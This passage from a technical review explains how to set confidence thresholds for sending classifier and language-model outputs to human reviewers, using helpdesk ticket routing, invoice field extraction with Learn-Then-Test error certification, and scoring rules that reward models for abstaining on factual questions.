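The threshold chosen in advance, 0.60, also had the lowest cost of the five on the test tickets. Compared with routing everything, it cut the cost by 38.1% and reduced the share of all tickets sent to the wrong queue from 15.3% to 3.5%. Reviewing everything would have cost 1 per ticket, more than routing everything.

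The best threshold was well below the 0.80 calculated from the costs because the classifier was underconfident. Based on the table, it got about 85% of tickets with scores between 0.60 and 0.70 right, and about 73% of those between 0.50 and 0.60. Its accuracy therefore reached the break-even level of 80% at a score of roughly 0.60. Setting the threshold at 0.80 would have cost 18% more than necessary, mostly for reviews of tickets that the classifier had got right.

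Three other trained classifiers saved similar shares, between 35.5% and 37.3%, but with different thresholds. DistilBERT, a small language model that Gupta fine-tuned on the tickets, needed a threshold of 0.90, the highest on the list. It had the lowest final cost, 0.396 per ticket, because it made fewer errors to begin with. The break-even formula gives a probability of being correct, so each classifier's scores need translating into that probability, by recalibrating them or by comparing the costs of several thresholds on labelled data.

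Gupta also repeated the analysis of logistic regression with 16 combinations of costs. In 14 of them, the chosen policy was cheaper than both routing everything and reviewing everything. In the other two, an error cost the same as a review or only a third more, so reviewers could save little or nothing.

### When the score is overconfident

Overconfidence is more expensive than underconfidence when errors cost much more than reviews. If 100 outputs score above the 0.98 threshold from the earlier example but only 92 are correct, accepting them all costs 800, while reviewing them all would cost 200.

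The prompted models in Gupta's study were severely overconfident. Gupta tested four small models, all well behind the best available in late 2026, on 1,000 of the test tickets. Each model received the category names and a ticket, then replied with a category and stated its confidence. Gupta also tried each model with three solved examples per category in the prompt, making eight setups.

The table gives two measures of the models' own confidence scores. It then gives the AUROC of an alternative score, which is the share of the eight setups that chose the same category.

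| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE of own score | AUROC of own score | AUROC of agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, examples | 47.7% | 0.386 | 0.664 | 0.590 |
| GPT-4o-mini, examples | 45.9% | 0.541 | 0.500 | 0.593 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, examples | 44.7% | 0.524 | 0.509 | 0.603 |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 37.8% | 0.428 | 0.513 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 37.6% | 0.456 | 0.655 | 0.694 |
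| Claude Haiku 4.5, no examples | 36.0% | 0.332 | 0.671 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no examples | 35.5% | 0.468 | 0.555 | 0.718 |
| Llama 3 8B, examples | 25.5% | 0.594 | 0.601 | 0.773 |

DistilBERT was 87.9% accurate on the same tickets, but the comparison is uneven because DistilBERT was trained on tens of thousands of labelled tickets, while the prompted models were given category names such as "Miscellaneous" and "Internal Project" without definitions. Llama with examples also gave unreadable replies in 15.1% of cases, often because it used up its 64-token limit on a preamble. A better prompt or a stronger model might do much better.

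With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave every ticket a confidence of 1.000 but got only 45.9% right. Any threshold would have accepted every ticket, at a cost of 2.7 per ticket, almost three times the cost of reviewing them all. Gupta corrected the scores with isotonic regression, fitted separately for each setup on 500 labelled tickets. This lowered every score from 1.000 to 0.480, below the 0.80 threshold, so every ticket would go to a person. The correction avoids the extra cost of accepting every ticket, but because the scores are still identical, they can't identify the 45.9% that were safe to accept.

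After the correction, the ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.049 across all eight setups, but the ranking was almost unchanged. At the break-even threshold of 0.80, seven setups sent every ticket to a person. Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples routed 19 of the 1,000 tickets, all correctly, and saved 1.9% compared with reviewing everything. That saving is uncertain because 19 correct answers out of 19 are consistent with a true accuracy as low as 82.4%.

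Agreement between the setups ranked the answers better than the model's own score in seven of the eight cases. The exception was the most accurate setup, perhaps because disagreement with weaker models is poor evidence of a mistake. Adding the logistic regression classifier as a ninth voter improved the ranking in every case, to an AUROC between 0.692 and 0.840. But a helpdesk that has trained that classifier could just use its answers, which are far more accurate. Routing by agreement also requires running every setup on every ticket, and Gupta did not calculate its cost.

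If scores are overconfident for only some categories, a single threshold accepts too many errors in some categories and sends too many correct answers to review in others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and reported a better trade-off between errors and reviews with a separate threshold for each category.

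### When reviewers make mistakes

Gupta assumed that people always sort tickets correctly. Suppose instead that a reviewer leaves or introduces an error with probability $r$, and that the error costs the same as one the machine makes. A review then has an expected cost of $c + rL$, so the system should accept an output when

$$(1-q)L \le c + rL, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q \ge 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}$$

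Lonkar derives this condition for financial documents. If a review costs 2, an error costs 100 and reviewers err on 5% of escalated items, the total expected cost of a review is $2 + 5 = 7$, with 2 for the reviewer's time and 5 for mistakes. The threshold then falls from 0.98 to 0.93. An output with a 95% chance of being right would go to review under the 0.98 threshold, but accepting it has an expected cost of 5, compared with 7 for reviewing it.

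With Gupta's costs, the same 5% error rate would lower the break-even probability from 0.80 to 0.75. If the logistic regression classifier's threshold stayed at 0.60, the reviewers' errors would add about 0.07 to the cost per ticket and reduce the saving from 38% to about 28%.

The value of $r$ should come from items near the threshold, since those are the ones whose routing is in question. Reviewers' accuracy on ordinary work is likely to overstate their accuracy on these items, as it did in the wildlife experiment. A second person can check a sample of reviewed items to estimate $r$.

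*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) simulated imperfect reviewers for a set of trained classifiers that together used weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. The system was 92.7% accurate by itself. Because missing a warm day counted as a serious error, it escalated many predictions that were probably right. Its accuracy on the escalated days was about 93%, so reviewers had to be more accurate than that to improve overall accuracy. Overall accuracy fell to 91.3% with reviewers who were 90% accurate and rose to 93.6% with reviewers who were 95% accurate.

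### When some mistakes cost more than others

A single error cost is often unrealistic. A helpdesk that treats a security incident as an ordinary request may lose far more than one that treats an ordinary request as an incident. Franc and colleagues set out the general form of Chow's rule, which works with any table of costs. If $C_{jk}$ is the cost of choosing label $k$ when the correct label is $j$, the expected cost of choosing $k$ for document $x$ is

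$$\sum_j P(j \mid x)\, C_{jk}$$

The system finds the label with the lowest expected cost and escalates the document if that cost is higher than the cost of a review.

Suppose a missed security incident costs 100, a false alarm costs 3 and a review costs 1, the costs Yu and colleagues used for the river. If $p$ is the probability that the ticket is an incident, labelling it "ordinary" has an expected cost of $100p$ and labelling it "incident" has an expected cost of $3(1-p)$. The system should accept a label only if its expected cost is no more than that of a review, which means $p$ must be at most 0.01 for "ordinary" and at least 0.667 for "incident". The confidence thresholds are therefore 0.99 for "ordinary" and 0.667 for "incident".

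A ticket with a 5% chance of being an incident falls between them. The expected cost is 5 for calling it ordinary, 2.85 for calling it an incident, and 1 for a review, so it should go to a reviewer. If no reviewer were available, the system should call it an incident, even though it is 95% likely to be ordinary.

On the river data, always choosing the likelier label cost about 2.62 per day, where 1 is the cost of one review. Choosing the label with the lower expected cost reduced this to 0.596, also without reviewers. Chow's rule with perfect reviewers reduced it further to 0.416 and sent 31% of days to review. Most of the saving came from taking the costs into account when choosing the label.

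Yu and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict when the system would be wrong, using six kinds of signal, such as disagreement between the system's component classifiers and how unusual the day's data were. This model ranked errors slightly better than the system's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, but its cost was higher, at 0.567 per day, because it sent 44% of days to review. It had to recognise error probabilities of around 1% after training on 1,195 days that included only about 100 errors.

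The separate model was much more useful for a classifier that the researchers had deliberately made overconfident. Applying Chow's rule to that classifier's raw scores cost 1.478 per day, more than reviewing every day. The separate model reduced this to 0.566. But on 12 other classifiers, Yu and colleagues found no clear difference in average cost between the separate model and simple recalibration that allowed a different correction for each predicted label.

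### Learning to defer

Even when it allows for imperfect reviewers, Chow's rule uses one value of $r$ for every item. But a helpdesk's staff may sort nearly all hardware tickets correctly and often misplace storage requests. Learning to defer trains the system on where the reviewers are strong or weak and replaces $r$ with $r(x)$, an estimate for each item. The threshold becomes $1 - r(x) - c/L$.

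Suppose staff get 1% of tickets that look like hardware problems wrong, and 20% of those that look like storage requests. With Gupta's costs, the thresholds are then 0.79 for hardware and 0.60 for storage. If the system is 70% sure of its answer, it should escalate a hardware ticket but keep a storage one. A person would be right about the storage ticket 80% of the time, but that improvement is too small to justify the cost of the review.

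Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained a classifier to make this choice itself. They added a "defer" output alongside the ordinary labels, so that the probabilities of all the outputs, including "defer", add up to one. For a document $x$ with correct label $y$ and human answer $m$, training minimises

$$-\log p_y(x) \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

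The first term always rewards a higher probability for the correct label. The second rewards a higher probability for "defer" only on examples the human got right, where $\mathbf{1}[m=y]$ is 1 rather than 0. With enough data and a flexible enough model, "defer" gets the highest probability when the human is more likely to be right than the model's best label. The training objective can also include a cost for the human's time.

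Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also lets the classifier specialise. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of items, where the human is perfect on one group and the classifier is too simple to handle both. A classifier trained alone fits both groups poorly, but if the human's answers are used in training, the deferral rule can send the first group to the human and the classifier can be fitted to the second.

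They compared their joint training method with training one model to do the task and another to predict whether the human would be right, then deferring to whichever was more confident. On a standard image-labelling task with only 2,000 training images, joint training gave a combined accuracy of 70.1%, against 62.3% for the separate models. The gain was much smaller on text. On 24,783 tweets, with a simulated reviewer whose accuracy depended on the author's dialect, joint training reached 92.9% and the separate models 92.4%.

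The main obstacle is getting the data, because each training example needs the document, the correct answer and an independent record of what the human decided. Many offices keep only the human's decision and treat it as the correct answer, so their records would show reviewers as always right. If reviewers have seen only escalated items, the records also contain no evidence of how well they would do on the rest.

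Mozannar and Sontag showed that a system can be trained with human answers for only some of the training items. They used 5,000 images with human answers to predict where people would err on 50,000 others. Even so, *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that theoretical work on these methods generally assumes the necessary labels and costs are available without a budget limit. Staff also change, and a rule fitted to one team's weaknesses may not suit the next. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites separate lines of research on missing human answers and on reviewers absent from the training data.

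A confidence threshold is much easier to add than a model's own option to defer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, explain that a threshold can be added to an existing model, while building rejection into the model may require a new training algorithm. An organisation that uses a commercial language model through an interface usually cannot add a "defer" output to it, though it can train a separate model to decide when to escalate. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) also cites a proof that finding the best classifier and deferral rule together is NP-hard even for simple linear models, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

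A confidence threshold is generally not the best possible rule unless the classifier is the best possible one, according to work by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that Mao reports. But a more flexible rule has to be learned from limited data and can easily turn out worse. On the river data, Yu and colleagues tried two versions of learning to defer, trained on 707 days with simulated reviewers who were 90% accurate. Even with perfect reviewers in the test, their daily costs were 1.048 and 1.310, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule and 1 for reviewing everything. The test kept the original classifier fixed, so it did not measure the benefit of training the classifier and the deferral rule together.

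A helpdesk with a few hundred double-checked tickets could measure how often its staff make mistakes in each broad category and put those rates into the threshold formula, without training a deferral model.

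## Invoices: judging extracted fields and limiting accepted errors

An accounts department may find it easier to limit the share of wrong values than to put a cost on each one. It might want straight-through processing, where values go from the invoice into the accounting system unchecked, provided no more than 1% of them are wrong. Two systems published in 2026 score each extracted field using many signals besides the model's confidence. A statistical procedure called Learn-Then-Test can then set the score threshold for accepting a value unchecked.

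### How a model fills in the fields

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so it can work directly from a scanned page. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from OCBC, a Singapore bank, and includes its prompt. The prompt accompanies the page image and lists the fields with a short description of each. For example, "amount_total_net" is the subtotal before tax and "amount_total_gross" is the grand total including tax. The model must return every field it finds, with the value exactly as printed and a confidence from 0 to 100, and omit any field it doesn't find.

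To extract the gross total, the model has to find the amounts on the page, pick the one that fits the description and copy its digits, and it can make a mistake at any step. Jin and colleagues added rules for amounts because models often confuse the net total, the gross total and the amount due.

The answer normally comes without a location on the page, as Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) found with *ExtractBench* (not the benchmark of the same name by Ferguson and colleagues). They also tested dedicated extraction products that do give locations. The best one had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 84.9% for giving the right value and page, but only 46.4% for giving the right value and the exact words. A reviewer may therefore have to search the page for the value before checking it.

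### Why the model's own confidence is a weak guide

In the OCBC tests, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite read a broadcaster's confirmation of an advertising order and gave its issue date as August 6, 2020, with a confidence of 0.995. It had copied the date correctly, but from a footer that recorded when someone printed the page. The order's actual date was July 21. On another document, Gemini named the company making a payment instead of the customer, with a confidence of 0.988. Qwen3.6-27B, the other model in the tests, named the right company with a lower confidence of 0.950.

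Misread characters cause a similar problem. Nitesh Kumar, who built the other system, points out in *Beyond Logprobs* that a model can copy garbled text and still give every token a high probability. Token probabilities measure how predictable the output was, which is only loosely related to whether the scan was legible.

Self-consistency does not help much if the model makes the same mistake every time. When Jin and colleagues sampled each document five times, the AUROC of self-consistency ranged from 0.544 to 0.728 across three datasets and two models. The AUROC of the models' verbalized confidence ranged from 0.550 to 0.736 and was higher in four of the six comparisons. Five samples also allow only a few different scores, so many fields tie and no threshold can separate them.

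### ExtractConf: reading the invoice in two ways

Kumar's system, ExtractConf, reads each document twice with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that much stronger ones have since replaced. One prompt, called Hunter, asks for the value of each named field. The other, called Mapper, asks the model to scan the whole document and list the values it finds. With Hunter, the model tends to invent values for absent fields, while with Mapper it tends to overlook values that are not prominent. A total that both prompts return is therefore more likely to be right than one that only Hunter returns.

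ExtractConf turns the two readings into 40 features. They include:

- statistics on the token probabilities from each reading
- whether the value appears in the output of a separate optical character recognition (OCR) program, and how well that program could read the area
- whether the two readings agree, and how far apart on the page they found the value
- how sharp the image is at that spot
- the type of field, such as date or number

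A classifier made of many small decision trees combines these into one score. Kumar trained it on 1,072 labelled fields from DocILE, a public collection of real business invoices, and tested it on another 267. GPT-4o had extracted 73.4% of the fields correctly.

| Score | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.705 |
| Self-consistency over five samples | 0.744 |
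| Classifier using token probabilities | 0.880 |
| Classifier using OCR signals | 0.896 |
| Classifier using everything except Mapper | 0.911 |
| Classifier using all 40 features | 0.928 |

Much of the improvement seems to come from training on labelled fields. The average log-probability scored 0.705, while a classifier trained on the field type and more detailed statistics of the token probabilities scored 0.880. An organisation with a thousand labelled fields and access to token probabilities could therefore get much of the benefit without OCR or image analysis. OCR signals did slightly better than token probabilities, and they can also be used when a model's token probabilities are unavailable.

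The small test set contains only about 71 wrong fields, so by a standard approximation the AUROC of 0.928 could be off by 0.03 or 0.04 in either direction. The lead over self-consistency is far larger than that, but the gain of 0.017 from adding Mapper, which Kumar treats as one of the main findings, is smaller.

The classifier's raw scores ranked fields well but were poor probabilities, with an expected calibration error of 0.199. Isotonic regression reduced this to 0.034 and left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.926.

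*Beyond Logprobs* also reports 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage, which is impossible on this test set. If 73.3% of all fields are correct, accepting 80% of them gives an accuracy of at most 73.3/80, or 91.6%, even with a perfect confidence score. The abstract gives the same 99.1% for "the top confidence band", so the figure probably describes a smaller group of fields.

Kumar then applied the invoice classifier to 828 fields from CORD, a collection of shop receipts, without retraining it. The AUROC fell to 0.858, still higher than that of the models' own scores on invoices, but the calibration error was 0.237. A simple correction fitted to receipts cut this error to 0.025. The correction needed labelled receipts, even though Kumar calls the result zero-shot. Kumar used five-fold cross-validation, which normally fits each correction on four fifths of the data, or about 660 fields here.

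### The OCBC system: legibility, position and rules

The OCBC system takes values that a model has already extracted and searches the OCR text for each one. If a value is nowhere on the page, it is strong evidence of an error. If it appears several times, the system has to consider each place. The system then computes 34 features in three groups.

The perception features concern legibility. They include the sharpness and contrast of the image around the value, the height of the print, the difference between the model's value and the OCR text, the share of easily confused characters such as 0 and O, and the model's verbalized confidence.

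The layout features measure whether the value is where that field usually appears. The system finds a nearby word that probably serves as the label, preferring one to the left on the same line, and computes

$$z = \frac{\text{position of value} - \text{position of label}}{\text{height of label}}$$

Dividing the distance between a field and its label by the label's height makes it independent of the scan's size. An amount 120 pixels to the right of a label 20 pixels high is 6 label heights away. The system retrieves up to 50 earlier documents whose text occupies similar parts of the page, and estimates how likely the field is to appear at that distance. If it finds no similar documents, it uses where the field appears in general. This is how it caught the wrong date in the footer, which got a combined score of 0.083, compared with 0.943 for the correct date.

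The validation features check, for example, whether a date exists, whether a bank account number's check digits are right, and whether net plus tax equals gross. They also check whether a second model returned the same value. In the tests, the arithmetic and format checks added little because the wrong values were usually well formed, but agreement between the two models was a strong signal.

A tree-based classifier combines all the features. When the two models disagree, the system can also keep whichever value scores higher, so some disagreements no longer need human review.

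Jin and colleagues tested the system on invoices from DocILE, synthetic invoices from FATURA, and advertising order forms from VRDU. Both models, Qwen and Gemini, were inexpensive and well behind the best available in late 2026. The combined score had an AUROC between 0.908 and 0.996. The table gives the percentage of fields the system could accept at three error targets, with Qwen first and Gemini second.

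| Documents | Score | 5% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DocILE | Verbalized confidence | 0.3 / 0.1 | 1.6 / 0.1 | 12.2 / 0.6 |
| DocILE | Combined score | 20.7 / 21.4 | 39.3 / 42.6 | 58.0 / 61.1 |
| DocILE | Combined, choosing between models | 28.1 | 49.4 | 66.5 |
| FATURA | Verbalized confidence | 0.1 / 1.4 | 0.1 / 7.0 | 0.4 / 18.1 |
| FATURA | Combined score | 62.4 / 66.6 | 66.3 / 70.5 | 74.8 / 79.5 |
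| FATURA | Combined, choosing between models | 68.4 | 72.3 | 81.6 |
| VRDU | Verbalized confidence | 1.5 / 0.1 | 2.9 / 0.1 | 10.4 / 0.2 |
| VRDU | Combined score | 25.7 / 35.9 | 60.5 / 66.9 | 78.7 / 79.7 |
| VRDU | Combined, choosing between models | 41.3 | 70.8 | 83.8 |

Self-consistency never allowed more than 1.4% of fields through, even at the 20% target.

Coverage was near zero even though verbalized confidence had an AUROC above 0.7 on DocILE. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks all the fields, while coverage at a low error rate depends on the fields ranked highest. The models gave many wrong values nearly the highest possible confidence, so even the top group contained too many errors.

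The DocILE rows are the best guide to real invoices, because FATURA's synthetic pages are clean and follow fixed templates. At the 5% target, the full system would accept 281 of every 1,000 DocILE fields, including up to 14 silent errors, and send the other 719 to reviewers. About 52% to 54% of the models' DocILE values were correct, compared with 73% in Kumar's test. The two studies used different models, fields and rules for matching answers, so their AUROCs do not show which scoring system is better.

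### Learn-Then-Test, step by step

A threshold fitted to one labelled sample may owe its low error rate there partly to luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test, which allows for luck:

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate $\alpha$, and the acceptable chance $\delta$ that the procedure picks a threshold whose true error rate is higher.
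2. Set aside labelled fields, called the calibration set, that played no part in training the model or the score.
3. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
4. At each threshold, count the accepted calibration fields, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
5. Calculate how likely it would be to see $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate were $\alpha$:

$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\,\alpha^{i}(1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

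6. Correct for having tested several thresholds, and keep those that pass.
7. Use the threshold with the highest coverage among those that passed. If none passed, send everything to review.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error rate among accepted fields is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. This holds however bad the score is, but with a bad score the procedure will accept few fields or none.

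The simplest case is a single threshold with no errors in the calibration set. The formula reduces to $(1-\alpha)^n$, and this must be at most $\delta$, so

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Certifying an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 accepted fields with no errors, and certifying 1% requires 299. If one accepted field is wrong, these numbers rise to 93 and 473. Only accepted fields count, so at 28% coverage, reaching 299 would require labelling more than 1,000 fields. Coverage would probably be below 28% with a 1% target, which would mean labelling even more.

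Testing several thresholds gives luck more chances. The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, so with ten of them, the 59 fields become 104. Fixed-sequence testing is usually less costly. It starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. In this made-up example, the target is 5% errors with 95% confidence:

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Sample error rate | $p$ |
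| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 0.016 |
| 0.97 | 250 | 5 | 2.0% | 0.013 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 0.099 |
| 0.90 | 500 | 25 | 5.0% | 0.55 |

Fixed-sequence testing passes the thresholds 0.99 and 0.97, then stops at 0.95, where 14 errors in 400 fields would be fairly likely even if the true error rate were 5%. It therefore certifies 0.97, which accepts 250 fields. Simply fitting the threshold to the sample would choose 0.90 and accept twice as many. Bonferroni would certify none of the four thresholds because it would require $p$ to be at most 0.0125.

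A related method, conformal risk control, limits the expected error, meaning the average over many possible calibration sets. This guarantee is weaker because any one calibration set may produce a threshold whose error exceeds the limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that the original method can also fail badly unless the loss moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. Selective risk can go up or down, so it does not meet this condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such cases, including selective image classification.

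### How much coverage a certificate costs

Bhaskar Gurram compared an average limit with a certificate on real model output in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 fields from the OCR text of 800 CORD receipts, and an automatic check marked 49.0% of the fields correct. Gurram randomly split the receipts into calibration and test halves 40 times. Both methods had a 10% error target, and the certificates used 90% confidence.

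| Method | Coverage | Average test error | Splits with test error above 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on expected error | 21.2% | 9.5% | 14 of 40 |
| Learn-Then-Test, fields treated as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 1 of 40 |
| Learn-Then-Test, adjusted for fields on the same receipt | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0 of 40 |
| Learn-Then-Test, whole receipts as the unit | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0 of 40 |

The method in the first row met its target on average, but about a third of the organisations using it would have had more errors than they planned for.

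The lower rows address the binomial test's assumption that errors are independent, which fails when one crumpled receipt produces several errors. Gurram estimates that such clustering roughly halved the effective size of the calibration set, so 59 fields might count as only about 30. Lonkar gives the same warning about invoices that share a supplier's template. Treating each receipt as one unit avoids the assumption, but it limits a slightly different quantity, the average error rate per receipt, and it certified nothing in 19 of the 40 splits.

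### Whether the OCBC figures are certified

Jin and colleagues say they use Learn-Then-Test and describe the resulting bound as guaranteed. But they do not state $\delta$ or the size of the calibration set, and their coverage figures look more like the result of fitting thresholds to the data.

A simple limit on coverage helps to check this. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses the fact that if a share $\mu$ of all outputs is wrong and the target is $\alpha$, any method must send at least this share to review:

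$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

Qwen got 39.8% of the 1,850 FATURA fields wrong. If at most 20% of accepted fields may be wrong, coverage (the share accepted without review) cannot exceed 75.2%. The reported coverage is 74.8%, just below that limit. At that coverage, about 1,384 fields are accepted, and at least 270 of them (19.5%) are wrong.

A certificate would have required a larger margin. Even if all 1,850 fields had been available for calibration, the binomial test at 90% confidence would have allowed only about 257 errors among 1,384 accepted fields, or 18.6%. A smaller calibration set would have allowed an even lower rate. Gemini's figures on FATURA are just as close to the maximum.

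The very low figures support the same conclusion. A coverage of 0.1% on FATURA is about two fields, but certifying a 10% error rate with 95% confidence takes at least 29 fields. This evidence is weaker, because an average over several splits could be that low if most of them certified nothing. Still, unless the researchers used a very low confidence level, the table is best read as showing the coverage available when someone already knows which answers are right. The large advantage over the models' own confidence would probably remain after certification, but the percentages would fall, most of all at the 5% target.

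### Limits of the guarantee

Learn-Then-Test assumes that future documents come from the same mix as the calibration set. A new supplier, a new scanner or a change of model can break that assumption without any visible sign. In *VERDICT*, P M, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to score values that Gemini 3 Flash had extracted. At a threshold of 0.90, 5.5% of the accepted values were wrong on documents like those in training, but 18.1% were wrong on notices filed by large shareholders. The AUROC fell from 0.940 to 0.611, so raising the threshold would have helped little.

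They also scored whether the system had found the right place on the page. For that score, labelling about 120 fields from the new source raised the AUROC from 0.641 to 0.905. They do not report the same test for the extracted values. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, using open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on tasks such as finding names and answering questions. In 16 cases, the model's overall error rate on the new data was above the target, and in 14 of those the error rate among accepted outputs was also above it.

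Even when the documents stay the same, the guarantee covers only the average over all accepted fields. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 fields, of which 50 are bank account numbers. If 20 of the account numbers and 10 of the other fields are wrong, the overall error rate is 3%, which is within a 5% limit, but 40% of the account numbers are wrong. Lonkar recommends a separate limit for each critical type of field, so that good results on easy fields cannot make up for bad results on important ones.

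Setting a separate error limit for each field type takes more labelled data. The OCBC researchers used 19 field types for DocILE. Again assuming no errors, certifying a 5% limit for each type takes at least 59 accepted fields of that type, or 1,121 in all. Being 95% confident in all 19 limits at once takes at least 116 of each, or 2,204 in all. Jin and colleagues say their procedure sets limits by field type, but their coverage table combines the types.

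Grouping fields can also increase coverage. Gurram divided the receipt fields into three groups by how clearly each value could be matched to a place in the text. Using a separate threshold for each group raised certified coverage from about 9% to 17%. But on a set of scanned forms where Sonnet 5 was more accurate, the same grouping lowered coverage from 28.0% to 14.9% because each group had fewer calibration fields.

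Field coverage is also a poor guide to how many invoices can skip human review. In the OCBC tests, the models extracted about ten fields per DocILE invoice. If the system accepts half of the fields, most invoices will probably still need a person to check at least one field. Neither Jin and colleagues nor P M and colleagues measured the share of whole documents that could pass without review.

Goh and Mueller's system, CONSTRUCT, scores a whole document without labelled training data. It calls a model five times to check the extracted output; some calls cover each field and others cover the document as a whole. It combines field scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one field scores badly. For four fields scoring 0.99, 0.98, 0.16 and 0.03, the ordinary average is 0.54, but the harmonic mean is about 0.10. CONSTRUCT ranks documents for review but does not guarantee a limit on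 errors, so an organisation would still need labelled documents to certify a threshold.

Those labels can be wrong as well. Goh and Mueller found major errors in the official answers of the popular extraction benchmarks they examined. In Gurram's study, a version of the system with a 10% error target had a measured error rate of 9.7% among accepted fields, but three people who rechecked 149 of those fields found only two errors (1.3%). Wrong labels explain part of the difference, since 21% of the supposed errors on receipts were correct values. The same proportion among accepted fields would lower the measured rate only to 7.7%, so either mistaken labels were more common among those fields or the sample was unusually clean. These mistakes made the certificate too cautious, but labels that mark wrong values as correct would make it too lenient.

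The published targets are also loose for payments. With the earlier costs of 100 for an error and 2 for a review, accepting a group of fields with 5% errors costs more than having accurate reviewers check them all. A payments team would more likely want an error limit of 1% or lower, but Jin and colleagues don't report coverage for limits below 5%. Lonkar calculates that certifying an error rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 critical fields with no errors, and more if many come from the same suppliers.

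## Question answering: telling or training a model to abstain

In the systems described so far, the model always answers, and a separate threshold determines whether a person should check the output. Developers can instead prompt the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, or reward it for doing so in training, which seems simpler. Most research on this approach uses short factual questions that the model answers from memory.

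### A scoring rule that rewards abstaining

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

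A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, giving it is worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Setting $L = t/(1-t)$ makes the right-hand side equal to $t$, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. At 0.9, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$, and one with a 95% chance has 0.5. The rule has the same form as Chow's.

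Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed stating such a rule in each test question. (They print the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model can then do well whether the penalty is low or high by adjusting when it abstains. Without a stated penalty, a model that often abstains loses points when wrong answers carry no penalty, and one that rarely abstains loses points when the penalty is high. The 2026 paper uses an equivalent version in which a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores $t$ and a wrong answer scores 0.

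### Whether models follow a stated threshold

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether open models adjust in this way. The main tests used four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training, for a total of 12 versions. Moon gave them 500 factual questions with the scoring rule at several thresholds, then repeated the test with an extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models abstained. The last two rows cover larger models that Moon tested separately.

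| Model | Rule only: 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | With extra line: 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the 12 versions | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 16 | 14 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

The extra line raised average abstention at the 0.75 threshold from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points without the line and by 0.8 points with it, although a higher threshold should raise abstention. Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. An instruction to say "I don't know" when appropriate, with no threshold, produced 55% abstention.

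A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one, unless the stated threshold changes its estimate of how likely it is to be right. With the rule alone, the 12 versions were inconsistent in this way on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the worst version on 40.1%.

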